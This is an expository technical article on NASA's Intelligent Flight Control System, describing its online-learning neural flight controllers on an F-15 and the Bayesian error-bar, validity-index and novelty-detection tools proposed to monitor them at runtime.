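# Runtime confidence and novelty estimates for online-learning flight control networks

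## NASA's learning flight controllers and the case for monitoring them

The Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) was a NASA research programme that put neural networks into the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, which a learning rule sets from data. In most engineering uses, learning stops before the product enters service, but the IFCS networks kept learning in flight so that the controls could adapt to damage no designer had planned for. Ground tests alone were therefore not enough, because the network's weights would soon change in the air. During the 2000s, NASA and researchers it funded tried to address this problem with software that runs beside a learning network and estimates how much its output can be trusted at that moment. Confidence estimates quantify the likely error, and novelty estimates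 flag data unlike the data of ordinary flight.

NASA wanted networks to learn in flight so that aircraft could survive damage. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues point out in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots have landed some severely damaged aircraft, usually because they were very skilled and very lucky. The programme aimed to reduce the need for both. Bosworth, its chief engineer, made the same case in his slides. The adaptive system had to soften the initial jolt of a failure, restore controlled flight, and reduce cross-coupling, in which a pitch command causes unwanted roll (or the reverse) once the aircraft is no longer symmetrical.

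### The aircraft and its simulated failures

According to Tech Briefs, the work began as a collaboration between NASA and Boeing Phantom Works, Boeing's research division, on the F-15 ACTIVE aircraft. By 2006, four organisations shared the work. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California ran the flight tests, and NASA's Ames Research Center, also in California, supplied the design method for the networks. The Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia built the networks into the control laws, and Boeing programmed the flight control computers.

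The aircraft was a pre-production F-15B with two canards (small forward wings) made from F-18 tail surfaces. Its flight control system had four redundant digital channels and no mechanical backup. The second-generation network ran outside that system, on a single research computer with no redundancy.

Engineers could simulate failures on the F-15 without damaging it. The aircraft is unstable in pitch when its canards are fixed, so the flight computer normally moves them with the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). By reducing or reversing that movement, engineers could imitate a change in the aircraft's aerodynamics. They could also freeze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produces about half the expected pitching moment and a good deal of roll. Bomben and colleagues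 report that with a stabilator locked four degrees from its normal trim position, the right stabilator had to deflect another three degrees to hold pitch, and each aileron moved by more than five and a half degrees to stop the roll.

### The first generation: learning a disagreement

The first-generation controller recalculated its feedback gains in flight from stability and control derivatives, which give the change in aerodynamic force or moment for a small change in flight condition or surface position. Errors in the derivatives therefore caused errors in the gains. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes two sources for the derivatives. A pre-trained network, which did not learn in flight, served as a compact lookup table for the healthy aircraft. A parameter identification algorithm estimated the same derivatives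 from sensor data during flight.

Where the two disagreed, the difference became the lesson for a third component, a Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) network:

increment to learn = in-flight estimate − pre-trained value

derivative for the controller = pre-trained value + DCS output

The in-flight estimates did not go straight to the controller because they were noisy, and good ones arrived only when the control surfaces were moving enough to reveal their effects. The DCS network smoothed the estimates and stored them by flight condition, so that it could recall a correction when the aircraft returned to a speed and angle of attack it had flown before. NASA called this long-term memory critical in its announcement of the first-generation flights, which SpaceNews carried.

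A DCS network is a set of cells scattered through the space of possible inputs, with links between neighbouring cells. When a data point arrives, the algorithm finds the two nearest cells. A Hebbian rule strengthens the link between them while other links fade. A Kohonen rule then shifts the nearest cell and its neighbours towards the new point. The algorithm also adds up the error at each cell and inserts new cells where the total is large. The network therefore develops many cells where the aircraft has flown and few or none elsewhere. For flight, the team split the job among five DCS networks to gain speed and accuracy.

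The parameter identification software checked each estimate's variance, information content and persistence, then attached a validity flag. The DCS network learned only from estimates that passed. These checks are confidence measures, as Tech Briefs describes them, but they apply to the data going into the network and don't measure how well the network has learned from it. Some derivatives were still hard to estimate because pilots tend to move several control surfaces together, which makes the surfaces' separate effects hard to tell apart. The team therefore cut the list of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13 and left the rest at their pre-trained values.

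The best test of the design came from a mistake. Engineers had trained the fixed network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft flew with round ones. They discovered this only after the 1999 flights, in which pitch handling had been poor. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the error in place to see whether the learning components would correct it, and in the summer of 2003 they mostly did. During a 15-second automated manoeuvre at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the first valid estimate of one pitch derivative appeared after about four seconds, and the DCS output began to move towards it. For the derivative that links pitching moment to angle of attack, two manoeuvres gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the baseline value. The estimates for vertical force were less repeatable, at 0.0017 in one run and 0.0030 in the other.

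In the 2003 flights, the system recorded the DCS output and sent it to the control room but never passed it to the controller, so the output did not affect how the aircraft flew. But Williams found in simulation that the identified corrections would have improved the predicted pitch handling by a full level on the standard scale, so the learning was probably useful.

### The second generation: learning a correction

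The second generation dropped parameter identification. Its designers called it "direct adaptive" because, as *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* explains, it reduces the error between desired and actual response without regard to the cause. (The terminology wandered. NASA's 2003 announcement had used "direct adaptive" for the first generation, which later NASA slides label "indirect".)

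Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe the control sequence in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The pilot moves the stick, and a reference model converts the movement into the rotation rate and acceleration that a well-behaved aircraft would produce. A dynamic inverse controller then uses a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the surface commands that should produce the desired acceleration. Because this model is imperfect, and badly wrong after damage, the aircraft's motion differs from the reference. A conventional feedback controller uses this error, its integral and its rate of change to correct some of the difference, and a Sigma-Pi network learns to supply further correction.

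The network's output is a weighted sum:

U = Wᵀ B

Here B is a list of fixed functions of the inputs and W the list of weights. The inputs include sensor readings, control commands and a constant bias. Learning changes only W, according to

dW/dt = −G (Z B + L |Z| W)

where Z is a learning signal computed from the tracking error, G sets the speed of adaptation, and the term with L restrains the growth of the weights. If the error is zero, learning stops. If it persists, the weights keep moving in the direction that should reduce it. The name Sigma-Pi refers to a sum of products, and Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe the network in that form, with its inputs multiplied together. The networks that actually flew left out the nested products to keep the number of weights down, as Burken and colleagues note.

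The designers added dead zones so that the weights would not adapt to small errors on a healthy aircraft. They set each dead zone at 120 per cent of the signal they saw in a simulated healthy aircraft, and they also capped the size of the weights. In the 2006 flights, the network's corrections reached the controls. Adaptation generally improved pitch control after canard failures, but results were worse for stabilator failures. With the left stabilator locked at trim, pilots gave a formation-flying task an average of 4 without adaptation and 5 with it on the Cooper-Harper scale of handling quality, where 1 is best and 10 means loss of control. A redesigned version later scored 3. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data, but their diagnosis of the fault is persuasive. One network input was the output of the feedback controller, so it rose and fell with the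 same error that drove the learning, and its weight tended to grow in one direction. With a delay of four or five computing frames between network and flight computer (at 80 frames a second), the growing weight and an oscillation between pilot and aircraft reinforced each other.

The pilots encountered oscillations even though a mathematical proof had already guaranteed that this architecture's tracking error and weights would remain bounded. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that proofs of this type, which use Lyapunov's method, do not give the size of the error bound or the time the system takes to get inside it, which are the quantities that matter to a pilot in close formation.

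### What certification asks for

Verification means checking that software meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that the finished system does what people need. In practice engineers combine the two as V&V. The resulting design-time evidence consists of reviews, analyses and tests completed before the system enters service.

At the time of the IFCS flights, the reference document for civil aircraft was DO-178B, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the aviation standards body RTCA issued in December 1992 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used in certification. Developers had to document their V&V carefully and show that the software met its intended function without harming other systems on the aircraft. For the most critical software, they also had to test its structure thoroughly and show that each condition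 in a decision independently affects the outcome. Jacklin and colleagues single out another requirement, that fielded software must behave as it did during V&V testing. DO-178B contained no explicit guidance for adaptive systems.

An online-learning network is hard to reconcile with that requirement because its weights, which determine its output, keep changing after testing even though the code does not. Structural coverage helps little, since the same few lines of the learning rule execute whether the weights are good or bad.

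In July 2005, according to Jacklin and colleagues, V. Santhanam of Boeing replied that adaptive software is still deterministic. Given the same inputs and initial conditions, it behaves the same way every time. He was right, and engineers can replay a recorded flight and reproduce every weight. This answers the vaguer worry that a learning controller is random.

That reply leaves a harder problem unsolved, because a replay covers only one history of inputs and damage produces histories that nobody has recorded. The initial conditions can't be controlled either, since the system may have to restart learning in mid-air, after a reboot or when the pilot switches adaptation on. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) distinguishes the deterministic controller from the nondeterministic environment it learns from.

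Jacklin and colleagues say the main V&V problem is to prove that learning converges repeatably, quickly and stably, and they give reasons to doubt that it always will. Depending on where it starts, a learning rule that moves downhill on an error surface can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its surroundings but worse than the best solution. Learning can also suffer once control is good, because the commands hardly change, sensor noise dominates the measurements, and an algorithm identifying the aircraft's response may fit the noise. Engineers can switch learning off at intervals or inject small deliberate movements, but both remedies are themselves hard to verify. All of this may have to work within a few seconds.

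Engineers could avoid the difficulty by not using a learning system. The long-established method of gain scheduling stores controller settings for a list of known flight conditions and switches between them. Jacklin and colleagues recommend such simpler methods where they work. However, engineers have to list the conditions in advance, and they cannot anticipate every way an aircraft might be damaged. If the controller has to learn in flight, it seems reasonable to do some of the checking in flight too.

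### Four questions for a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is software that checks another component while that component runs. Monitoring a learning controller raises four questions that are easily confused but can have different answers at the same moment.

The novelty detector is based on Support Vector Data Description (SVDD), which draws a boundary around data from ordinary flight and flags anything outside it as unfamiliar. A locked stabilator will probably produce such data at once. The flag would be correct, but the network exists to handle this kind of situation, so an unfamiliar input is not by itself a reason to switch the network off.

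A DCS network may have many well-trained cells around Mach 0.75 and very few around Mach 0.9. The validity index measures how much the network can be trusted in each region, using statistics gathered during learning. This differs from measuring whether the data are familiar, because a network can learn unfamiliar data well or familiar data poorly. For example, after half a minute with a jammed surface, the data may still lie far outside the nominal boundary even though the network has learned them fairly well.

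The Confidence Tool estimates how far off the network's output may be using Bayesian error bars, a band around the output that should contain the true value with a stated probability. This is more demanding than answering the other two questions, because the estimated size of the error can itself be wrong. Jacklin and colleagues concede one important weakness, that the tool cannot distinguish a local learning solution from the global one.

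None of the three estimates shows whether the aircraft will remain controllable. A network might compute an excellent correction that the remaining surfaces have too little authority to carry out; Bomben and colleagues say that recovery depends on the severity of the failure and on the reserve of control power. A poor network output need not mean a lost aircraft either, since the F-15 flew acceptably with no adaptation when its stabilator was locked at trim. Jacklin's 2006 slides accordingly show controllability assessment as a separate job, in the part of the system that monitors the aircraft's health, and Gupta and colleagues analyse handling qualities separately from their confidence results.

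### Who built the tools, and where they ran

The Confidence Tool came from NASA Ames, where Gupta and Schumann worked through contractor or partner institutes. Their 2004 paper, *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, presented it as useful both before deployment and as a monitor in operation. Staff and contractors at Dryden joined the later work on the tool and on handling qualities.

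The novelty detector came from West Virginia University. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues there applied it to the first-generation design and paired it with stability monitors, which track whether a DCS network's learning is settling down. NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance funded part of the work through its Software Assurance Research Program, managed through the agency's Independent Verification and Validation Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. The US National Science Foundation also provided funding. NASA was paying for both the learning controllers and much of the work to determine whether they could be trusted.

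It is unclear whether any of these tools ever ran in flight. Gupta and Schumann report simulations on a software model of the F-15. Gupta and colleagues used Dryden's F-15 simulator, and Liu and colleagues used one that the university had developed. The only hint of a flight test is in Jacklin's 2006 presentation, where a slide on the Confidence Tool is headed "Tested on NASA Dryden IFCS F-15" and the next slide shows the tool's output during a two-degree stabilator failure. That plot could have come from the real aircraft, in which pilots could select that failure, or from Dryden's simulator of the same aircraft. The slides do not specify which.

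Other monitors did fly. The first generation had a safety monitor that compared checksums of the derivatives with stored limits, which would catch an absurd value but presumably not a plausible wrong one. For the second generation, *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes two safety monitors in the flight control computers. One disengaged the network whenever the aircraft left a set envelope of speed, attitude and acceleration. This was too slow in a simulated runaway pitch command. The monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft still reached about 10.5 g. The team therefore added a "floating limiter", a moving window around the network's command. Small, quick changes stayed within the window, but a command that pushed steadily in one direction reached its edge. Learning then stopped, and if the push continued, the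 aircraft reverted to its conventional control laws. The limiter held the peak in the simulated runaway to about 2.3 g.

Both monitors used the behaviour of the aircraft and the size and speed of the command, and neither estimated whether the network had learned correctly. Larson and colleagues do not list the Confidence Tool or a novelty detector among the safeguards. Jacklin's slide does not rule out a flight test of the Confidence Tool, but all the results whose test setting is certain come from simulation.

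## Bayesian error bars on the network's output

After a few seconds of noisy data, many different settings of a network's weights fit the data about equally well. The more their outputs for the next input differ, the less the data have determined the network's answer. A Bayesian error bar measures this spread in outputs. The calculation starts with a probability distribution over the weights, updates it to a posterior distribution as data arrive, and works out how much the output could vary as a result. Gupta and colleagues describe NASA's Confidence Tool as deriving the distribution of the network's output from this posterior.

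The method was about a decade old when NASA took it up. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) showed how to put error bars on the weights and output of a network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce error. *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, by Buntine and Weigend, derived similar approximations at about the same time. Buntine worked at RIACS, a research institute at NASA Ames where Schumann later worked, but the Confidence Tool papers of 2004 and 2005 do not cite him. Gupta and colleagues do list Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, which teaches MacKay's method. Researchers had considered a safety-critical use in cars before aviation. *Point-wise Confidence Interval Estimation by Neural Networks* compares Bayesian error bars with two alternatives on data from a car's engine management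 system.

### From a prior to an error bar

The calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The prior is usually a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with variance 1/α for each weight. The precision α is the reciprocal of this variance, so a large α makes large weights improbable.

The second ingredient is a noise model. Suppose that each training example pairs an input x with a target t, the value the network should have produced. The model treats the target as the network's output, for some fixed but unknown weights w, plus random noise:

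t = y(x, w) + noise, with noise variance 1/β

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed targets. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−M(w)), where

M(w) = (β/2) Σ (tₙ − y(xₙ, w))² + (α/2) Σ wᵢ²

The first sum runs over all the examples so far and the second over all the weights. M is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which engineers often add anyway to stop a network from fitting noise. The weights that minimise M, written w*, are the most probable ones.

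To get an error bar, one also needs to know how quickly the probability falls away from w*. For most networks the posterior has a complicated shape, so MacKay's method approximates it by a Gaussian. Near its lowest point M resembles a bowl, and the approximation replaces it with an exactly quadratic bowl:

M(w) ≈ M(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*)

Here A is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. A small change in the weights spoils the fit in a steep direction, so the data have determined that combination of weights well, while in a shallow direction the weights can move a long way with little effect on the fit. The inverse, A⁻¹, gives the variances of the weights and the correlations between them.

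The last step carries this uncertainty through to the output. For small changes in the weights, the output changes by gᵀ(w − w*), where g is the gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to each weight at the current input. Adding the noise gives the output variance:

σ² = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

If the errors are Gaussian, the 95% band extends 1.96σ on either side of the output. Gupta and Schumann also assume normally distributed errors when they relate their band to a standard deviation.

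The noise term 1/β remains however long the network trains. The weight term gᵀA⁻¹g shrinks as examples arrive, but only for inputs that resemble those examples. If the output for an input depends on a poorly determined combination of weights, its error bar is still wide.

### Networks that are linear in their weights

For a Sigma-Pi network the Gaussian posterior is exact. The output is the weighted sum WᵀB, so the gradient g is simply B. Squaring the error of a weighted sum produces a quadratic in the weights, and the prior contributes another. M is then a perfect bowl with a single lowest point and the same curvature everywhere:

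A = αI + β Σ BₙBₙᵀ

(I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) Software can also update the uncertainty one example at a time without storing the whole history:

new A⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹ g gᵀ A⁻¹) / (1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g)

This suits a flight computer, which has only a fraction of a second for each cycle. The update does not use the target t, so the uncertainty depends on which inputs the network has received and how many, not on how well it predicted the targets.

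A network with a hidden layer, meaning a layer of adjustable units between its inputs and output, doesn't have this property. Its gradient and Hessian change as the weights change, M can have several minima, and the quadratic approximation describes only the one where learning settled.

Even for a Sigma-Pi network, "exact" has a narrow meaning. It applies to the posterior under the assumed prior and noise model, and a flight controller strains the model before any failure occurs. The derivation requires a target for every output. The first-generation network had one in its derivative increments, but the second-generation network learned from tracking error and had no measured value of the correct correction. It also adjusted its weights gradually, so they need not have equalled w* at any given moment. If the network's actual weights are ŵ, the expected squared error of its output becomes

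1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g + (gᵀ(ŵ − w*))²

The final term accounts for the lag between the network and the best fit to its data. Without that term, a band around the network's output is too narrow while the network still lags behind that fit. Gupta and Schumann compute their error bars from "the history of training data" and the network's parameters, but do not define the targets or mention a correction for this lag.

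### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

NASA's papers call the band a confidence interval. In statistics, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if one repeated the data collection many times, would produce intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. Rivals and Personnaz construct such intervals for neural networks, using least squares and the same linear approximation to the output.

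The Confidence Tool's band is a Bayesian credible interval because it comes from a posterior distribution over the weights. Given the observed data, the prior and the noise model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside the band. That is closer to what a pilot would want to know than how often such bands would be right over repeated trials, since the aircraft suffers one particular failure that nobody will rerun.

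For a network linear in its weights, with known noise and a very weak prior, Bayesian credible intervals and classical confidence intervals are numerically the same, but their difference in meaning still matters for verification. The 95% in a credible interval follows from the assumptions, so if those are wrong, a program can compute the interval correctly and still produce bands that contain the true value only half the time. Calibration, the agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency, must be checked separately against known values.

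A smaller ambiguity is that Gupta and Schumann write that the "actual (true) value" lies within the band, which could mean either a new noisy measurement or the underlying noise-free value. The band describes where a new measurement should fall if it includes the 1/β term. Without that term, it describes the noise-free value and can be much narrower.

### The Confidence Tool in practice

Gupta and Schumann named their software CT/OLNN and built it on the project's existing F-15 model in Simulink, a graphical program for simulating control systems. It handled Sigma-Pi networks and networks with a single hidden layer, and they expected engineers could easily modify it for others. Schumann and Liu (2006), in *Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller*, defined two measures for individual weights: the sensitivity of the output to a weight, and the confidence in the weight itself.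 These correspond roughly to g and A⁻¹, the two ingredients of the weight term, and could help an engineer find which weight is responsible for a wide band.

According to Jacklin and colleagues, the tool needs only two tuning parameters, which engineers can easily compute from preliminary information about the process noise and the measurement noise. Measurement noise comes from the sensors, and process noise is random disturbance to the system itself, such as a gust of wind. They consider having so few parameters a strength, and it is, because every adjustable parameter in a monitor has to be verified. But the width of the band depends directly on those parameters. Once the network has seen plenty of data, an engineer who assumes a noise standard deviation half as large as the real one gets a band about half as wide as it should be.

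Gupta and Schumann consider it necessary to show that the modelling error stays below a given threshold across the whole operating envelope. Before flight, engineers could use the tool to help show this by simulating many conditions and looking for those in which the band becomes too wide. Jacklin and colleagues suggest that a modified version could guarantee the maximum network error for certification.

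That modification would have to be substantial. A Gaussian distribution is unbounded, and a 95% band excludes one value in twenty by design. At 80 computing frames a second, a perfectly calibrated band would miss the true value four times a second on average. Widening the band reduces misses but makes the result depend more on the far tails of the assumed distribution, which are the hardest part to check.

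In flight, the tool could provide a signal to stop and start adaptation. Jacklin and colleagues do not specify whether a wide band should stop adaptation or start it. A wide band might mean that the network is unreliable and should stop learning. But Gupta and colleagues interpret the wide band after a simulated failure as a sign that the network still has to adapt, which is a reason to let it continue. A narrow band could also justify a stop, since further learning on a well-controlled aircraft may only fit sensor noise.

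Other proposals would turn the output into information for whoever is flying. In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues pair the Confidence Tool with an "envelope tool", also Bayesian, and pass estimates of handling quality from both to a flight planner. On the F-15 the planner is the pilot, but they also had autonomous spacecraft and drones in mind. In *Validation and Verification of Aircraft Control Software for Control Improvement*, a master's project with Schumann on its committee, Pham (2007) suggests using a confidence tool's output to indicate pilot compensation, the extra effort a pilot makes to overcome an aircraft's faults. This would be one input to an automated version of the Cooper-Harper rating. The link seems weak, since a pilot may have to work hard to fly an aircraft even when its network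 has learned all it can.

### When the aircraft changes

The derivation assumes that the same unknown weights generated every example, which means that the aircraft does not change while data accumulate. Learning flight controllers are designed to handle changes in the aircraft, so the assumption fails when they are needed.

A network with one weight is enough to show the consequence. Let its basis function always equal 1, so that the output is simply the weight. Set the prior precision α to 1 and the noise precision β to 100, which corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The network then sees 100 samples that average 0.2. The precision of the weight is

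A = 1 + 100 × 100 = 10,001

and the most probable weight is very close to 0.2. The output variance is 0.01 + 1/10,001, which gives a 95% band of about ±0.20.

Now the aircraft suffers damage that raises the correct output to 0.8, and ten samples arrive that average 0.8. The precision rises to 11,001. The new estimate is

100 × (100 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 11,001 ≈ 0.25

and the band, still about ±0.20, runs from 0.06 to 0.45. The true value lies far outside. The band has even become slightly narrower, because the calculation counts the ten new samples as further evidence about the same weight. Without the noise term it would be only ±0.02.

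The error on each new sample was about six times the noise standard deviation, but with a fixed noise precision the variance does not depend on the observed errors. Ten samples that agreed perfectly with the old estimate would have produced error bars of the same width.

The old data also delay recovery. The band does not include 0.8 until about 206 new samples have arrived, roughly two for every old one. That ratio stays nearly constant as the history grows, so after an hour of ordinary flight, the band would take about two hours of damaged flight to include 0.8.

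MacKay argues that the Bayesian approach helps to detect poor underlying assumptions, and in this example it could. The first sample after the damage falls well outside its predicted band, and after ten samples the total squared error is about four times what the noise model allows. However, the error bar formula doesn't include that comparison, so it has to be programmed as a separate check. The check also needs a measured target, which the second-generation network lacked.

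### What might have widened NASA's band

In NASA's simulations, the band widened after a failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. The basic formula cannot produce this behavior in the one-weight example, so either the tool did more than apply the formula or the failure changed something that the example holds constant. The meaning of the band depends on which of several possible explanations is correct.

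The tool might have re-estimated the noise from the errors. MacKay's full framework does this. In Thodberg's summary of it, making predictions, estimating the weights and estimating the scale parameters occupy separate levels of inference. The usual estimate of the noise variance is

1/β = Σ (tₙ − yₙ)² / (N − γ)

where N is the number of examples and γ is the number of weights that the data have determined well, here about 1. In the example this gives about 0.04 after the ten new samples, and the band grows to ±0.39. It still misses 0.8, because the estimate remains close to the old value.

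A limited memory would correct the estimate faster. If the calculation kept only the last ten samples, it would soon use only data from the damaged aircraft. The band would hardly widen, because the memory would always hold ten samples, unless the software also re-estimated the noise or emptied the memory when it detected a failure. With re-estimated noise, the band would reach about ±0.7 when half the samples were old and half new. Tech Briefs reports that the F-15's first-generation parameter identification used a recent window of data to accommodate changes in flight condition, but this was a different component and is not evidence about the Confidence Tool.

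A Kalman filter does something similar by treating the weight as a quantity that drifts. Before each new sample it adds a little process noise to the weight's variance, so the old data gradually lose their influence. With an added variance of 0.001 per sample, the estimate in the example reaches about 0.77 after ten samples, and the band includes 0.8 after about four. The width stays at ±0.23 throughout. As long as the noise settings are fixed, the observed errors do not affect the variance either.

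The inputs might have changed instead. Suppose the network has a second weight whose basis value was 0 in healthy flight and becomes 0.5 after the failure. The healthy-flight data contain no information about this weight, so it still has its full prior variance of 1, and the band jumps to about ±1.0 before the network makes any error. After ten samples, the band narrows to ±0.21. The basic formula with fixed noise works well here on its own. The estimate reaches 0.80 because the network can assign the change to the second weight and leave the first one alone.

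| Calculation | Band when the aircraft changes | Band after ten new samples | Contains 0.8 after ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, fixed noise | 0.20 ± 0.20 | 0.25 ± 0.20 | No |
| All data, noise re-estimated | 0.20 ± 0.20 | 0.25 ± 0.39 | No |
| Last ten samples only, fixed noise | 0.20 ± 0.21 | 0.80 ± 0.21 | Yes |
| Memory emptied at the failure | 0 ± 1.97 | 0.80 ± 0.21 | Yes |
| Drifting weight (Kalman filter) | 0.20 ± 0.23 | 0.77 ± 0.23 | Yes |
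| New input becomes active | 0.20 ± 1.00 | 0.80 ± 0.21 | Yes |

Under the basic formula, the band for a Sigma-Pi network does not depend on how the weights move, because neither g nor A depends on their values. In a network with a hidden layer both do, so the band can change as the weights move. A tool could also measure how much each weight has varied recently and treat that as the weight's uncertainty, but this would no longer be the posterior variance derived above.

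The accounts published between 2004 and 2006 do not show which of these happened. Gupta and Schumann give neither a formula nor a cause in their two-page paper. Gupta and colleagues refer readers to that paper and to a 2003 conference paper by Schumann, Gupta and Stacy Nelson for details of the tool.

The noise seems unlikely to have been re-estimated, because Jacklin and colleagues describe parameters that engineers compute from preliminary information about the noise. They name process noise and measurement noise, the two that a Kalman filter requires. Jacklin's 2006 slides describe a tool that evaluates the network from the variance of its parameters, without knowing their correct values, and the diagram shows the network's weights and a block labelled "Filter". This suggests a calculation that tracks the weights over time, though the diagram doesn't show what the filter did.

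Changed inputs are at least as plausible an explanation. The second-generation network that flew took the feedback controller's output as one of its inputs. That output rose with the tracking error, so a failure could have widened the band through g even with fixed noise. Gupta and Schumann also report that confidence fell temporarily on the healthy aircraft after a pilot command. A command changes the inputs without any damage to the aircraft, but it also makes the weights move. In their failure runs, the surface jammed at the same moment as the pilot's command, so the causes can't be separated.

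How a pilot or engineer should read the band depends on why it widened. If it widened because the inputs changed, it was partly a measure of novelty, and a failure that kept the inputs within their familiar range could have gone unnoticed. If it widened because the weights were moving, a narrow band meant that learning had settled, whether or not the network's output was correct.

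## The validity index for Dynamic Cell Structure networks

The validity index is based on the errors the network actually makes, which the basic Bayesian formula leaves out. For each region of the input space, software compares the network's output with the values it should have learned. The resulting interval is wide where errors have been large or there have been few samples.

The idea of a validity index came from chemical engineering. *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds* (Leonard, Kramer and Ungar, 1992) introduced a "validity index network" that produced a confidence interval with each prediction. The three researchers, then at MIT, described the calculation in a patent, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*.

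### Error bounds for a radial basis function network

A radial basis function network consists of units that each respond to inputs near a particular point, the unit's centre. The response of unit h to an input x is

a_h(x) = exp(−‖x − c_h‖² / r_h²)

where c_h is the centre and r_h sets how far the unit's influence reaches. The response is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero with distance. The network's output is a weighted sum of these responses.

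The method also uses the response to measure how strongly a training example belongs to a unit. An example at the centre counts as one sample, and a more distant one counts as a fraction. Adding these values over all the examples gives n_h, the effective number of samples for the unit.

The next ingredient is the residual, the difference between the target and the network's output. A network usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so Kramer and colleagues obtain residuals by cross-validation. They train several networks, leave some examples out of each, and measure the errors on the examples left out. They then calculate s_h, the standard deviation of the residuals around unit h, weighting each example by its membership. The 95% limit for the unit's mean residual is

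CL_h = t s_h / √n_h

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with n_h − 1 degrees of freedom. It is about 2 for large samples and much larger for small ones, because a few residuals give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For a new input, the network averages the limits of its units according to how strongly each responds:

CL(x) = Σ a_h(x) CL_h / Σ a_h(x)

Far from all the training data, every unit's response approaches zero, but this average is a ratio and approaches the value for the nearest unit. The interval can therefore be narrow where the network has no data. To correct this, Kramer and colleagues add a separate estimate of the local density of training data, which falls to zero away from the units. They also offer a simpler check, which treats an input as extrapolation if no unit's response exceeds 0.5.

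The researchers tested both checks on a sine curve with 50 noisy examples between −1 and 1. The simple check flagged inputs below −1.27 and above 1.09. The density estimate's limits, −1.1 and 0.99, were closer to the true ones. The confidence band widened where the researchers had added more noise, and also where they had supplied fewer examples without increasing the noise.

In a simulated chemical reactor, the 95% band contained all 114 training examples. This is weak evidence of calibration, because a 95% band should miss about six of 114 values and the final network had trained on these examples. Kramer and colleagues doubt that the residuals are exactly Gaussian and say only that the limits indicate the relative accuracy of predictions. An index of relative accuracy can show where a network is least reliable even if its 95% level is wrong.

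### From radial units to cells

Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2005) brought the index to DCS networks in *Predicting with Confidence*, defining it as "an estimated confidence interval associated with each DCS output". A larger index therefore means less trust in the output, despite the name. Liu's dissertation, *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (2005), adds that the software collects the necessary statistics while the network adapts.

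A DCS network suits the method because its cells already divide the input space into regions. The first-generation F-15 design also supplied a target for every output. With as few changes as possible, the 1992 calculation becomes:

1. For each training sample, find the best-matching cell, the one nearest to the input.
2. Add one to that cell's sample count n, and add the squared residual to its running total.
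3. Divide the total by n − 1 and take the square root to get s, then compute the cell's half-width, t s / √n.
4. For a new input, find the best-matching cell and its linked neighbours, and average their half-widths with the weights the network uses to blend their outputs.

These steps are a reconstruction from the radial basis function version, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm may differ, for instance in how it weights the neighbours.

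Liu calls the computation straightforward and efficient. The network has to find the nearest cell anyway, so each sample adds only a few arithmetic operations. A network with 100 cells would store 200 numbers for each output, while a full Bayesian calculation for 100 weights needs a matrix with 10,000 entries, about half of them duplicates.

Cross-validation would take the most computation. For the reactor, Kramer and colleagues trained 115 networks for each of about 25 designs, which took about eight hours on a workstation of the time. An online-learning network can use less computation by predicting each new target before learning from it, so that every sample serves first as a test. If the software measures residuals after learning, they will tend to be too small.

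### What the interval covers

Suppose that the residuals in a cell have a standard deviation of 0.04. With 25 samples, t is 2.06 and the half-width for the mean residual is

2.06 × 0.04 / √25 ≈ 0.017

With four samples, t rises to 3.18 and the half-width to 0.064. Kramer and colleagues also give a formula for individual values, t s √(1 + 1/n), which is the one they plot in their examples. The two formulas give very different results as data accumulate:

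| Samples in the cell | Half-width for the mean residual | Half-width for an individual residual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.017 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.078 |

More data make the estimate of the mean residual more precise, but they don't make individual residuals smaller. After 10,000 samples, the interval for the mean is about a hundredth as wide as the interval for a single residual, but the network still misses its targets by 0.04 or more about a third of the time.

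The phrase "estimated confidence interval" could mean the interval for the mean or the wider one, and which matters depends on the source of the scatter. If the scatter is noise in the targets, the network may have averaged it away. Its output error could then be much smaller than the residuals, and the interval for the mean is a reasonable guide. But if the correct derivative varies within a cell and the network smooths this out, the residuals are real errors in the output. The wider interval would then be safer, because the controller uses one output at a time.

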